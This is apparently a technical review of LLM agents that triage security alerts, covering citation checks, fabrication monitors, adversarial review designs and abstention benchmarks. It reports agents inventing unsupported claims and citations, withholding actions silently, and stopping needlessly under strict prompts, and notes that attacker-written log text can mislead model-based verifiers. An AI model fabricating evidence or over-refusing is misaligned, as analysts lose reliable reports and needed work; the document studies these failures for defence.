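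In 28 cases, answering the question properly required the table. Without it, Sonnet made an unsupported claim about the source in 26 of them, and 22 of those claims happened to be right. A test that graded only the final answers would have counted those 22 guesses as successes. With the table, Sonnet gave a correct and supported answer in 24 of the 28 cases.

A simple program that matched text and looked up labels got all 64 actions right, including those where the correct response was to abstain. The two models each got 15 wrong, even with the table. It is therefore better to look up citations with code than with a model. When a SOC exports a ticket or passes it to another agent, it should include the ledger entries so that the next reader doesn't have to guess what the citations mean.

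Requiring agents to fill in a source field doesn't achieve much by itself. In *Bounded Autonomy in the SOC*, Addington made an agent propose security actions in a fixed format that required a source and a log identifier for each stated reason. Checking only the format reduced the rate of harmful or incorrect actions on unusual but safe activity from 14 to 10 per cent. The full system, which also checked each action against rules and records about the company's machines and staff, reduced it to zero. The test had only 50 synthetic cases, but the small effect of the format check makes sense, since an agent can put a real log identifier beside any claim, whether or not the log supports it.

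### Checking an answer against tool output

Kaynar and colleagues compared agents' answers with what their tools had returned. Their Monitor, a second model combined with ordinary code, checks the final answer in four stages:

1. **Find the values.** Code extracts the main values in the answer and looks for them in the tool output. If it finds none of them, it sends the answer back.
2. **Ask for a restatement.** If the answer contains no checkable value, as in "the logins look normal", the Monitor asks the agent to state its result again and checks the new version.
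3. **Recompute totals.** Code recalculates sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. It does this before the first stage can reject an answer, because a correct total may not appear in any tool's output.
4. **Check the question.** A model looks for answers to a materially different question, such as a count of Monday's logins when the task asked about Tuesday's.

An agent whose answer fails can revise it once. After an error appears during the task, the Monitor also supervises the agent under the recovery rules on retries and honest reporting. The table shows results for all 2,100 runs with a fault, plus a separate row for partial data.

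| Outcome | No Monitor (%) | Stages 1 to 3 (%) | All four stages (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 45.6 | 54.7 | 56.3 |
| Honest failure | 37.1 | 31.9 | 33.0 |
| Fabricated | 17.3 | 13.4 | 10.8 |
| Fabricated after partial data | 38.3 | 40.7 | 32.1 |

Overall, the Monitor raised correct recovery from 45.6 to 56.3 per cent and cut fabrication from 17.3 to 10.8 per cent. Correct answers rose most for the two Llama models, from 19 to 39 per cent and from 33 to 55 per cent. Some of that gain may come from coaching, because the supervising model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was stronger than any of the agents. Claude Haiku 4.5 fabricated less often with the Monitor, but its share of correct answers fell by 5.7 percentage points. The agent took about 11 steps per run, and supervision added an average of 6.4 model calls.

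An early version asked a model whether the answer was fabricated. Of its 118 rejections, 46 were of wrong answers and 39 were of correct ones, so it was little better than chance at telling them apart. Kaynar and colleagues attribute this to the model judging correctness without any way to verify it. Code can search the tool output for a number without judging whether the answer is plausible.

The first stage rejects an answer only if none of its main values appears in the tool output, so a triage note with the correct sign-in time and an invented address could pass. For triage, the code should check each value separately. It still couldn't look up a verdict such as "benign", so the claims behind the verdict need their own checks.

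### A correct total from incomplete rows

Suppose an agent investigates failed logins on a finance employee's account. It queries the SIEM for all of the company's failed logins that day, but the SIEM returns only the first 1,000 of 4,000 rows, without a warning. Twelve of those rows involve the employee, so the agent writes "12 failed logins on this account, consistent with a forgotten password", although the full log contains 600 failed logins on the account.

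This answer passes every stage of the Monitor because it contains a checkable value, a recount of the retrieved rows also gives 12, and it addresses the question. The 32,000-dollar revenue total that an agent calculated from half of the rows would also pass. In both cases, the arithmetic is right and the agent has invented nothing, but the evidence doesn't cover the claim.

This is why the Monitor reduced fabrication least when data was partial, from 38.3 to 32.1 per cent. In 224 of the 324 runs with this fault, the Monitor never intervened, because it starts supervising after an error and a cut-off result doesn't produce one. The obvious remedy is to add the labels for tool results to the check, so that software could reject any total, or any claim that something is absent, if it rests on a search labelled "partial" or "failed".

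### Real records that don't support the claim

A citation can point to a real, complete record that doesn't support the claim, as with the finance employee's calendar entry. Wang and colleagues found similar cases in agents' investigation reports. In one report, an agent claimed that a program contacted its controller every ten minutes, but cited two connections almost 75 minutes apart. In others, agents cited the creation of a scheduled task as evidence that the task had run.

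Agents also cite only part of the evidence they need. Across eleven models, Wang and colleagues found that agents retrieved sufficient evidence for 44.3 per cent of the provable attack steps, but their citations supported only 25.0 per cent. The citations supported 42.8 per cent of steps that one record could prove, but only 11.6 per cent of those that needed two particular records. An analyst who follows a single citation may therefore find a relevant record that doesn't prove the claim, even though the agent also retrieved the record that would complete the proof and didn't cite it.

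Some citations can't prove anything about the incident. *LLM-Based Agents for Software and Systems Security* (2026), a survey, describes a SOC system that linked 99.6 per cent of its claims to sources. Those sources were MITRE ATT&CK, Sigma and CVE, which are collections of attack techniques, detection rules and known vulnerabilities. An entry in one of them can describe what a password stealer does, but proving that one ran on the laptop requires a record from that laptop.

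Checking whether a claim is supported means comparing it with the content of the record. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (Sanayei, Dumitru and colleagues, 2026) describes Sauron, a system that does this when it grades other agents' completed work. An investigating model proposes claims, each with a type and a location in the saved record of the work. Code fetches the material at that location and compares exact values. For claims that need interpretation, a separate model call receives only the claim and the cited material, so the investigator's reasoning can't influence it. This second model must reject claims that add facts, causes or words such as "always" that the material can't establish.

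Claims about "all" or "none" need evidence that covers the whole set. In larger batches, Sauron uses another model call to check this. It also requires a claim of absence to match the scope of the search. Applied to the finance employee's ticket, these checks would work as follows:

| Claim in the note | What the agent could cite | Check | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Endpoint logs place the laptop on a hotel network" | Nothing | Look for the record in the ledger | Rejected, because no tool returned it |
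| "Calendar confirms travel" | A real calendar entry | Compare the trip's dates with the sign-in | Rejected, because the trip was last month |
| "No suspicious activity on the device" | A search with zero rows | Compare the period searched with the period the log covers | Rejected, because the log has no data for that day |
| "97 per cent confidence" | Nothing specific to this alert | Ask which evidence produced the figure | Removed, because it reflects how common harmless alerts are |

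Sanayei and colleagues tested a grader called Sauron on 637 pairs of agent runs, one faulty and one clean in each pair. The faults included invented claims and actions that reported success but changed nothing. Sauron detected 97 per cent of the faults and raised false alarms on 2 per cent of the clean runs. Two other graders that received the complete record of each run detected 74 and 84 per cent of the faults, with more false alarms, so access to the evidence was not enough by itself.

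In a separate test, removing the isolated reader lowered Sauron's F1 score, which combines missed faults and false alarms, from 0.96 to 0.93. Sending the exact claims to that reader instead of to code made almost no difference. In the Monitor, by contrast, a model's judgement failed and code did better. The model in the Monitor's early version had a much harder task, because it was asked broadly whether an answer was fabricated, while Sauron's reader gets one sentence and the material it cites.

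Sauron graded a personal assistant's work, and nobody has tested it on SOC tickets. Text written to influence the verifier can mislead its model-based checks, which is a serious weakness when attackers control part of the logs. Sauron also has to return "met" or "unmet" for every requirement, so a triage version would need a third result, "insufficient evidence".

### How far to trust a support checker

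Even when a source is real, it remains hard to decide whether a passage supports a sentence. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) reaches that conclusion for legal citations. In *Evaluating and Guarding Citation Faithfulness in Agentic Scientific Synthesis*, Goo, Kim and colleagues (2026) ran five automated checkers on the same AI-written scientific answers. Each checker flagged between about 3 and 18 per cent of the citations as unsupported. The checkers largely agreed on which citations were good, but often disagreed on which to flag.

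On 208 examples that people had labelled, GPT-4o caught 92 per cent of the unsupported citations but also rejected 54 per cent of the supported ones. AttrScore-3B, a small model, erred the other way, accepting 90 per cent of the supported citations but also 46 per cent of the unsupported ones. A vendor's claim that 97 per cent of its agent's statements are supported therefore means little unless the buyer knows which checker produced the figure and how closely that checker agreed with human judgement.

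Goo and colleagues propose choosing the threshold from labelled examples. Suppose analysts collect 99 claims they know are unsupported, and the checker gives each a support score. To catch at least 90 per cent of such claims, the SOC sorts the scores from lowest to highest and uses the 90th as the threshold, because (99 + 1) × 0.9 = 90. It then flags every new claim that scores at or below the threshold. The 90 per cent guarantee holds on average, and only if new unsupported claims resemble the 99 examples. A new type of alert, or an attacker who writes misleading text into the logs, could break that condition. Even when the guarantee holds, a poor checker will reach the target only by flagging many supported claims.

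None of these checks can detect what the agent left out. *How Do LLMs Cite?* (2026) points out that a model can produce an answer from memory and then attach a source that happens to confirm it. A triage agent that has already settled on "benign" could do the same with real log records, citing three that fit and ignoring a fourth that doesn't, and every sentence in its note would still pass. Software can catch some of these omissions by comparing the note with the ledger and the list of required evidence, then showing the analyst any relevant records the note omits.

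## Independent review and a higher standard for closing alerts

An agent that reviews its own verdict mostly replaces one mistake with another, and checking its citations can't reveal evidence that it never fetched. Tsegai and colleagues measured how self-review fails, then built AIDA (Adversarial Investigation and Dialectical Analysis), which uses separate model calls for the review and sets a higher standard for closing an alert than for escalating one. AIDA missed 3.1 per cent of the attack alerts in ALERT-BENCH, compared with 40.4 per cent for the best of the five earlier versions. However, the published counts imply that this improvement occurred before the review step, which only removed false alarms.

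### How AIDA reaches a verdict

A language model plays three of AIDA's four roles, and ordinary code plays the other. They share an append-only ledger, which means that the software can add entries but never change them. A round of investigation has five steps:

1. The Strategist reads the alert and requests searches, up to five per round.
2. The Executor, which is ordinary code, checks each request, runs it against the SIEM and retries temporary failures. It then writes the result to the ledger as records found, no matching records or a failed call.
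3. The Strategist commits to a classification, either true positive or false positive, and cites the ledger entries that support it. If it has used all five searches, it must classify the alert on the evidence it has.
4. The Adversary receives the alert, the classification and the retrieved evidence, but not the Strategist's reasoning. It looks for the Strategist's factual claims in the ledger. It then cites evidence against the classification or names missing information that could change it, and rates the strength of its objection from 0 to 1.
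5. The Judge reads the classification, the objection and the evidence. It either gives the final verdict or names what the Strategist should look for in another round. There can be at most three rounds.

The early commitment gives the Adversary a fixed claim to test. Because it hasn't read why the Strategist found something suspicious, it has to look for support in the records. On the finance employee's ticket, it should notice that no ledger entry mentions a hotel network and object that the laptop's logs are missing. Tsegai and colleagues scored only the verdicts, not the claims behind them, so their results don't show how often the Adversary catches an invented fact.

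The review is only partly independent. In each test, the same model played all three roles. The Adversary also can't run searches, so it can review only the records that the Strategist fetched.

### The rule for closing an alert

AIDA requires concrete evidence of malicious activity to escalate an alert. Dismissing one requires either positive evidence that the activity was harmless or an investigation complete enough to justify closing the alert. A search that finds nothing is not enough by itself to dismiss an alert.

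The Judge's prompt words the dismissal rule differently. It allows a dismissal if the evidence gives a benign explanation for the activity, or if the alert itself contains no sign of attacker tools, reconnaissance or anomalous behaviour. Reading the alert's text is a much weaker test than completing a search, because an alert about an intruder who logs in with a stolen password may contain nothing odd.

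The ledger also does little to help the Judge decide whether a search was complete. It separates empty searches from failed ones, but the published design has no entry type for a truncated result or a log source that has stopped reporting. The Judge would have to estimate completeness from the records it has.

Begimher and colleagues grade their agent's investigations with a model that makes the opposite presumption, that no security activity took place until a report gives concrete evidence beyond the alert. This makes sense for grading because an agent that merely restates the alert gets no credit. A triage judge with the same presumption would close every alert for which the evidence was missing.

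### Seven mail logins in three minutes

Tsegai and colleagues illustrate AIDA with an alert for a successful login to a mail server. The Strategist found seven successful logins to one account, all from the same internal address within three minutes. It classified the alert as a true positive, with a stated confidence of 0.95, on the grounds that the logins were too fast for a person.

The Adversary pointed out that the ledger contained no failed logins and no logins from outside the network, and that a mail program reconnecting would produce the same pattern. The alert carried the label of a known attack technique, the use of valid accounts, but the detection software attaches that label to every successful login. The Adversary rated its objection 0.85. The Judge found no concrete evidence of malice, considered the account's login history complete enough and closed the alert.

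That verdict was right, but no record established that a mail program had reconnected. An intruder with the correct password and access to an internal machine would also produce successful logins and no failures. The published trace, which is condensed, includes no check of the machine at that address.

### Results on the same alerts

AIDA used the same model (GPT-4.1), search tools and 1,247 alerts as the five earlier versions. The table gives the range for those five. Some counts are calculated from published rates.

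| Measure | Five earlier versions | AIDA |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks missed (of 225) | 91 to 158 | 7 |
| Benign alerts escalated (of 1,022) | 1 to 69 | 12 |
| F1 score (1 is perfect) | 0.371 to 0.744 | 0.958 |
| Investigation load (%) | 8.5 to 14.0 | 18.4 |
| Tokens per alert | 5,075 to 33,438 | 33,942 |
| Cost per alert (US dollars) | 0.016 to 0.107 | 0.109 |

AIDA caught 23 of the 26 attacks that all five earlier versions had missed. It sent a larger share of alerts to analysts than they did, but attacks alone made up 18.0 per cent of the alerts, so very little of that work was wasted. AIDA took 12.7 seconds on average to investigate an alert, and each investigation cost 11 cents, so 100 alerts a day would cost about 11 dollars.

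Nearly all of this success was against web scanning. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts from the hidden-directory search and the WordPress scan, but missed four of the other five attack alerts. Five alerts are too few to estimate a rate for other attacks, but the 3.1 per cent figure clearly applies to only one kind of attack. Simply escalating every alert from the two web-server rules would have given a higher F1 score, 0.989.

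The attacks in the second scenario included password cracking and data theft. AIDA caught 19 of the 20 attack alerts and escalated two of the 317 benign ones, for an F1 score of 0.927. With so few attack alerts, the 95 per cent interval for the miss rate runs from about 1 to 24 per cent. The one miss followed the web-path search that returned only the original alert. The Adversary and the Judge both accepted the dismissal because they had only that record to read.

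### What produced the gain

In the main test, the Judge changed the Strategist's classification on 31 alerts, all of them benign alerts that the Strategist had marked for escalation. It did not catch any attack that the Strategist had dismissed. Without the Judge, the system would therefore have missed the same seven attacks and wrongly escalated 43 benign alerts instead of 12.

Tsegai and colleagues also tested removing one role at a time, using a subset of 300 alerts that included 54 attacks. The counts in the table are calculated from their published rates.

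| Roles kept | Attacks missed (of 54) | Benign alerts escalated (of 246) | F1 | Tokens per alert |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strategist only | 4 | 5 | 0.917 | 6,737 |
| Strategist and Adversary | 3 | 9 | 0.895 | 14,589 |
| Strategist and Judge | 2 | 4 | 0.946 | 15,383 |
| All three | 4 | 1 | 0.952 | 36,988 |

The Strategist alone missed as many attacks as the full system and used less than a fifth of the tokens. The full system's F1 was 0.035 higher, but the difference is not statistically significant. Removing the Adversary lowered F1 by 0.006, well within the margin of error.

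Removing the Judge lowered F1 by 0.057, with a 95 per cent interval of 0.008 to 0.131. But the Adversary also made the final decision in that test, so the result may mainly be evidence against letting the challenger decide.

The Judge may add little once the Adversary has rated its own objection. In the main test, the Judge overturned all 31 classifications where the rating was 0.8 or higher and upheld all 1,216 where it was 0.2 or lower. A simple threshold on the rating would have given the same verdicts. The model may be better at criticising a classification than at making the final decision, but no ablation tested this.

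It is harder to explain why the Strategist did so much better than ReAct, which used the same model and could also make five searches. On the full set of alerts, ReAct's F1 score was 0.625, while the Strategist's classifications before review work out at about 0.897. One difference is the Executor, which tidies the search results and labels them. Another is the Strategist's prompt, which contains several instructions aimed at wrong dismissals:

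- It describes dismissal as the higher-stakes decision.
- After an empty search, the Strategist should try other search terms, time windows and related identifiers.
- In scans and other single-step events, the alert's own text may be the only evidence, so finding nothing else doesn't make the alert benign.
- If the alert contains the fingerprints of an attacker's tool, the Strategist should prefer to escalate it even when it finds little else.

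The advice about scans suits this benchmark well because almost all of the attacks were scans. Tsegai and colleagues adjusted the role instructions using 170 other alerts from the same scenario. They excluded those alerts from the reported results, but the prompt could still be tailored to that scenario's attack. The unchanged prompt also performed well in the second scenario, which is some evidence against such tailoring.

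None of the ablations removed these instructions or gave them to ReAct, so the study can't separate the effect of the prompt from that of the Executor and the ledger. Running ReAct with the Strategist's prompt would be an easy way to test the prompt's effect on its own.

Based on the search logs, AIDA seems to have mostly avoided empty searches and didn't necessarily get better at interpreting them. Only ten of its 225 attack investigations included an empty result, while each earlier version had between 97 and 208 such investigations. AIDA still dismissed the attack in four of its ten.

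AIDA also searched more before dismissing an alert than before escalating one, averaging 4.79 tool calls against 2.27. The earlier versions had not consistently done this. Some of the difference is probably because web scans show up quickly in the logs, but the extra calls weren't all wasted. An average of 2.78 searches returned records before a dismissal, compared with 1.93 before an escalation.

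For a SOC on a limited budget, these results favour improving the investigator's instructions and search tools first. A separate judge would be worth adding if false alarms were a problem. To catch missed attacks, a reviewer would probably need to run its own searches, which AIDA's Adversary can't do.

### When more searching doesn't settle the question

With GPT-4.1, every investigation in the main test ended in the first round without the Judge requesting more evidence, so those results don't show whether such requests help. Some of the open models that Tsegai and colleagues tested on the 300-alert subset used further rounds more often. With GPT-OSS 120B, the further rounds corrected seven wrong classifications and made no correct ones wrong. With Llama 3.1 8B, they corrected 18 but made 33 correct ones wrong.

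The choice of model had a much larger effect than the choice of roles. The counts here are again calculated from published rates.

| Model in all three roles | Attacks missed (of 54) | Benign alerts escalated (of 246) | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 49 | 43 | 0.098 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13 | 30 | 0.656 |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 21 | 5 | 0.717 |
| Gemma4 31B | 0 | 31 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3.5 9B | 4 | 1 | 0.952 |

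Qwen3.5 9B matched GPT-4.1 and beat models many times its size. A company could run a model that small on its own hardware and keep its logs in-house. Gemma4 caught every attack, so a SOC that mainly wants to avoid missing attacks might prefer it despite its lower F1 score. Anyone who changes the model should repeat the whole test, because the structure doesn't guarantee the result.

AIDA also has no stop state, so in the third round the Judge must choose between true positive and false positive, however little evidence it has. In the example of the finance employee's sign-in, the Adversary points out that the laptop's logs are missing, the Judge requests them, and the Strategist searches again but finds nothing because the laptop was offline. After three rounds there is still no concrete evidence of malice, no proof of travel and no complete search. Neither verdict meets AIDA's standard,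 so the Judge has to break one of its rules.

The prompt stresses the consequences of missed attacks, which should push the Judge towards escalation. It also calls for a confidence below 0.5 when more evidence would be preferable but the Judge must commit to a verdict. A SOC could send those cases to an analyst with a note of what evidence is missing, but Tsegai and colleagues don't describe doing this. Adding "insufficient evidence" as a third verdict would be simpler.

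### How other multi-agent systems compare

Three other systems divide triage between agents but check the investigator differently. *CORTEX* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2025) sends each alert to specialist agents for particular types of event, and another agent combines their findings. *I2C-GRPO* (Zloof, Shuster and colleagues, 2026) pairs an investigator with a critic that can reject its conclusion. *WARDEN* (Zane, master's thesis) uses a challenger only for severe or uncertain alerts. The three systems were tested on different alerts, so the miss rates below can't be used to rank them.

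| System | Who checks the investigator | When evidence is insufficient | Attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIDA | A challenger that can't see its reasoning, then a judge | Up to three rounds, then a forced choice | 3.1% of 225 |
| CORTEX | No separate challenger | "Undetermined", which counts as needing no action | Not published |
| I2C-GRPO | A critic that sees its reasoning | The critic sends the case back, with no limit | 13.7% of 400 |
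| WARDEN | A challenger that sees its reasoning | "Needs human review" | Not measured |

CORTEX achieved an F1 score of 0.78 for alerts that needed action, compared with 0.66 for a single agent with the same tools. It took 152 seconds per alert instead of 45 and used more than five times as many tokens. Wei and colleagues also report that the false-positive rate fell from 24.9 to 14.2 per cent. However, they define that rate using "non-actionable predictions that disagree with ground truth", which would normally mean alerts the system wrongly closed, so it is unclear which type of error fell.

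CORTEX escalates an alert if any of its specialists does, but each specialist follows its own policy on missing data, which may allow the alert to be closed. For a risky Office 365 login, CORTEX looks for other recent high-risk activity and doesn't escalate if the query returns no rows. The query would also return no rows if the log source were dead. When the user's directory record is missing, CORTEX closes an alert about a newly added account but escalates one about a changed authentication method. Every specialist's policy needs a rule against closing alerts on missing data, because the agent that combines the findings may not receive any indication that data was missing.

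Zloof and colleagues provide some evidence that a critic can't make up for a poor investigating model. They changed only the investigating model in tests on 1,400 alerts from a network that included a denial-of-service attack. An untrained model with 4 billion parameters flagged 96 per cent of the benign alerts as malicious but caught only 45.5 per cent of the attacks. An investigation ended only when the critic accepted the verdict, so the critic must have accepted many wrong ones.

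After training that rewarded it for pursuing important evidence, the same small model caught 86.3 per cent of the attacks and flagged 4.9 per cent of the benign alerts. Its F1 score rose from 0.236 to 0.869. As with AIDA, most of the improvement came from a better investigator. Zloof and colleagues do not report how often the critic rejected each model's conclusions, so the critic's contribution is unknown.

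WARDEN's challenger changed even less. Zane ran the system on 60 real alerts that analysts at a working SOC had chosen to submit. The challenger reviewed 35 of them, adjusted the confidence score on four and changed no verdicts. This is unsurprising, because the challenger sees the investigator's reasoning and is prompted to generally agree if the evidence is varied and consistent with that reasoning. It did find gaps in the evidence that the investigator then filled, but a count of changed verdicts doesn't capture this.

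Unlike AIDA, WARDEN can leave an alert undecided. In one case, an administrator had removed about a dozen accounts, mostly those of former staff, from the company's most privileged group. This looked like routine cleanup, but WARDEN couldn't find the record showing which machine the administrator had logged in from, so it couldn't rule out a stolen password. It returned "needs human review" and listed finding that record as the first task. WARDEN gave the same verdict on 32 of the 60 alerts, leaving those for analysts to decide.

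## What stopping costs and how to test for it

An agent that always stopped would never wrongly dismiss an attack, but it wouldn't save any time. In a SOC with 100 alerts a day, an agent that stopped as often as WARDEN did would leave people about 53 to investigate, or about 40 hours of work at 45 minutes each. WARDEN's alerts may have been harder than usual because analysts chose them.

### When closing is cheaper than reviewing

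Let p be the probability that an alert is an attack, given everything the agent has found. If the agent closes the alert, the expected loss is p multiplied by the cost of a missed attack. If it passes the alert to an analyst, the SOC pays for a review whatever the alert turns out to be. Closing is therefore cheaper only when:

p × cost of a miss < cost of a review

If a review costs $30 and a missed attack costs $30,000 (both figures are invented), the agent should close an alert only if p, the probability that the alert is a real attack, is below 30/30,000, or 0.1 per cent. An agent that is 99 per cent sure an alert is harmless should therefore still pass it on.

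The rule assumes that analysts recognise every attack they review. If they catch only half, a review is worth half as much and the threshold doubles to 0.2 per cent.

Chowdhury and Tanvir (2026), in *Decision-Aware Trust Signal Alignment for SOC Alert Triage*, use a nearly identical threshold, the cost of a false alarm divided by the combined cost of a false alarm and a miss. They set the cost of a miss at ten times that of a false alarm, which gives a threshold of 9.1 per cent, and tested the rule on two conventional classifiers with simulated analysts. They also added a safeguard that escalates "high uncertainty" alerts, those with a probability between 45 and 55 per cent. This could never change a decision, because all of those alerts were above 9.1 per cent and would be escalated anyway. A band for uncertain alerts is useful only if it surrounds the threshold the SOC uses.

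The cost of a miss is the hardest figure to estimate, partly because one intrusion can raise many alerts. In ALERT-BENCH, one attack campaign raised all 225 attack alerts, so even the version of the agent that missed 158 of them gave analysts 67 chances to notice the intruder. Suppose a missed intrusion costs $30,000, but wrongly closing one alert has only a one in ten chance of making the SOC miss it. The expected cost of wrongly closing an alert is then $3,000, and the threshold rises to 1 per cent.

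A SOC should apply that discount cautiously, since a gap that leads an agent to dismiss one alert may lead it to dismiss the rest. Some alerts also matter more than others. Tsegai and colleagues report that AIDA missed one of the two alerts about an attempt to gain administrator rights. It escalated nearly all the web-scanning alerts from the same campaign, but an analyst may give another scan little attention.

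### Why the share of attacks matters

AIDA caught 96.9 per cent of attacks and escalated 1.2 per cent of benign alerts in a test where 18 per cent of alerts were attacks. In most SOCs, attacks are far rarer. Suppose an agent with the same error rates handles 10,000 alerts that include 10 attacks. On average, it would catch 9.7 of the attacks and escalate about 120 of the 9,990 benign alerts, so under 8 per cent of its escalations would be attacks.

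| Attacks per 10,000 alerts | False escalations | Escalations that are real (%) | Closed alerts that are attacks (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,804 (as in ALERT-BENCH) | 96 | 94.8 | 0.69 |
| 100 | 116 | 45.5 | 0.03 |
| 10 | 117 | 7.6 | 0.003 |
| 1 | 117 | 0.8 | 0.0003 |

Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* makes this argument about detection software. Harmless activity is so much more common than attacks that the false-alarm rate limits the software's performance. A triage agent faces the same problem one stage later.

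The last column shows how the base rate affects whether an agent should close alerts. At $30 a review and $30,000 a miss, closing an alert is justified only if the chance that it is an attack is below 0.1 per cent. In ALERT-BENCH, 0.69 per cent of the alerts AIDA closed were attacks, so it should not have closed any. With 10 attacks in 10,000 alerts, the same error rates would put that share far below the threshold.

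We can also use this example to work out how much extra caution is worth. Reviewing all 10,000 alerts would cost $300,000, and so would closing them all and missing 10 attacks. With the agent, the SOC would pay about $3,800 for reviews and lose about $9,300 to missed attacks. Further stops could save at most $9,300, which pays for 311 reviews. If the agent made further stops on more than about 3 per cent of all alerts, they would cost more than they saved, even if they caught every remaining attack.

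That limit is an average based on invented costs and error rates from one benchmark. If an important log source fails, p rises for every alert that depends on it, and stopping on all of them may be right until the outage ends.

### How to measure stopping

To find out whether an agent stops at the right times, a SOC needs some alerts with complete evidence and some with a decisive gap. It can then calculate:

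- the correct-stop rate, which is the share of alerts with a decisive gap on which the agent stops
- the needless-stop rate, which is the share of alerts with complete evidence on which it stops
- the error rate among the alerts it decides, with wrong closures and wrong escalations counted separately.

A useless agent can score well on any one of these measures. It can get a perfect correct-stop rate by always stopping, or a perfect needless-stop rate by never stopping. In the Oslo study, GPT-5-mini made no wrong decisions about the quiet period, but only because it labelled every run uncertain.

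Li (2026) shows formally, in *Non-Degenerate Risk Certification for Automated Security Decisions*, how a system can meet an error target by deciding few alerts. The share of all alerts that it decides wrongly equals the share it decides multiplied by its error rate on those, so a system that decides 5 per cent of alerts and gets every one wrong can meet a 5 per cent target. Li noticed the problem when a conventional classifier met its target by deciding no alerts, although this didn't happen again when Li retrained it.

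Li's remedy is to also require the system to decide a minimum share of alerts. Suppose it must decide at least 50 per cent of all alerts and may decide at most 5 per cent of all alerts wrongly. Then at most 10 per cent of its decisions (5/50) can be wrong, and it must decide at least 45 per cent of all alerts correctly.

Li also shows that coarser labels can hide errors. If a grader accepts "suspicious activity" as the right answer for both a stolen password and a port scan, an agent that confuses the two will look more accurate than it is.

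When one agent stops more often than another, it may be better at recognising gaps or simply quicker to stop on everything. Signal detection theory separates the two with a measure called d′:

d′ = z(correct-stop rate) − z(needless-stop rate)

Here z converts a percentage into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. An agent with 70 per cent correct stops and 15 per cent needless stops has a d′ of 0.52 − (−1.04), or 1.56. An agent with 85 per cent correct stops and 30 per cent needless stops has a d′ of 1.04 − (−0.52), which is also 1.56. The second agent stops on more of the real gaps, but it is no better at telling them apart from complete evidence. The choice between the two agents should depend on the costs of their errors.

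### What paired tasks reveal about stopping

In *AGENTABSTAIN*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) built a benchmark of 263 task pairs for agents that do things such as book travel, manage files and send payments. Each pair has a version the agent should complete and an altered version in which one change makes it wrong to proceed. In one task, the agent has to confirm that the approved version of a legal document dates from 2024 and then write a briefing from it. In the altered version, the file's details give 2024 but the official registry gives 2025, so the agent should stop and report the conflict.

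A pair counts as correct only if the agent handles both versions properly. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero, and one that chooses at random can't average more than 25 per cent.

Of the 17 models, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored highest at 59.5 per cent, followed by Claude Opus 4.7 at 59.4. The average was 45.7. Models correctly handled 80.6 per cent of the tasks they should have completed but only 59.1 per cent of those they should have stopped on. How well a model completed tasks hardly predicted how well it stopped when it should have.

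Visible tool failures were among the easier cases. When a necessary tool kept returning errors and nothing could replace it, Opus 4.7 stopped in 96 per cent of the pairs whose normal version it had completed. When sources contradicted each other, it stopped in only 53 per cent. None of the benchmark's eight scenarios covers the failure that matters most in triage, a search that succeeds but silently leaves out records.

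In some scenarios, the reason to stop appeared only after the agent had started work. In 74 per cent of the failures in those scenarios, the agent received that reason in a tool result and carried on. Labelling missing data may therefore not be enough unless software also stops the agent from closing an alert when a required search has failed.

In 17.8 per cent of the runs where agents should have stopped, they withheld the action but gave no refusal, question or warning. In a SOC, an alert abandoned this way could sit unassigned in the queue, so the software should send any unfinished investigation to a person.

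Liu and colleagues then tried a stricter prompt on three models. They instructed the agent to check that the request was clear, consistent and achievable, and that no tool result contradicted it. If any check failed, the agent was to refuse or ask for clarification.

| Model and prompt | Correct stops (%) | Needless stops (%) | Both versions right (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, original | 44.0 | 5.4 | 40.1 |
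| Gemini 3 Flash, strict | 75.1 | 11.5 | 62.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, original | 43.0 | 7.6 | 36.9 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, strict | 67.0 | 9.5 | 58.2 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, original | 79.0 | 18.8 | 59.1 |
| Claude Opus 4.7, strict | 92.9 | 40.7 | 51.2 |

The prompt helped the two models that rarely stopped and harmed the one that was already cautious. Gemini's d′ rose from 1.49 to 1.90, so it became better at recognising when to stop. Opus's d′ barely changed (1.73 to 1.77), which means it mostly stopped more often. If a triage agent's needless-stop rate rose by as much as Opus's did, 10,000 alerts with complete evidence would produce 2,190 extra reviews, or $65,700 at $30 each. The researchers wrote the strict prompt with the benchmark's scenarios in mind, so an ordinary SOC prompt would probably help less.

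A similar benchmark, *Agentic Abstention* (Luo, Wen and Wang, 2026), adapts existing tests of online shopping, command-line work and question answering. As Liu and colleagues describe it, some tasks become impossible because the request rests on a false premise or something is missing, such as the item the shopper wants. The benchmark measures whether and how quickly agents stop. Stopping late does little harm if the agent can only read logs, but more if it can also lock accounts.

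### A test that removes evidence

A SOC can build its own pairs from old alerts. A quick version appears in D3 Security's *100 Wrong Verdicts a Day*, which recommends making a data source unreachable during a product demonstration and watching whether the product still gives a verdict. This is worth trying, but an unreachable source usually returns an error, which is the kind of failure agents handle best. A fuller test would go as follows:

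1. Collect alerts whose answers the SOC already knows, from past incidents, attack exercises and well-documented false alarms. Keep those that the agent judges correctly when it has all the logs.
2. For each alert, pick the log source that settles the question. Ask an analyst who hasn't seen the alert to judge it without that source. If the other logs still support a sound verdict, the source isn't decisive, so choose a different alert.
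3. Replay the alert against a copy of the SIEM in each of the versions below, and change nothing else.
4. Run every version at least three times.
5. Compare the verdicts, and check that the handover note names the missing source.

| Version | Right result | What a different result suggests |
|---|---|---|
| All logs present | The known verdict | The agent is unreliable even with full evidence |
| Decisive source returns an error | Stop | It ignores visible failures |
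| Decisive source returns zero rows and a success status | Stop | It treats missing data as proof of absence |
| Decisive source breaks off before the key record | Stop, or recover the record with a narrower search | It accepts partial data |
| An irrelevant source is missing | The known verdict | It stops whenever anything is missing |

Engineers should delete the records from the copied log store instead of editing the tool's response, so that the test also covers any software that checks whether a source was reporting. If the agent can't find out that the source wasn't reporting, a wrong verdict is a fault in the tools, and a better prompt won't fix it.

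One test uses an older ticket like the finance employee's, but with complete laptop logs that show the employee using the laptop in a hotel abroad at the time of the sign-in. The agent should return "benign" when it has those logs and "insufficient evidence" when they are removed. If it still returns "benign" without them, the logs probably never affected its verdict. An ordinary accuracy test would count "benign" as correct both times, because the alert was harmless.

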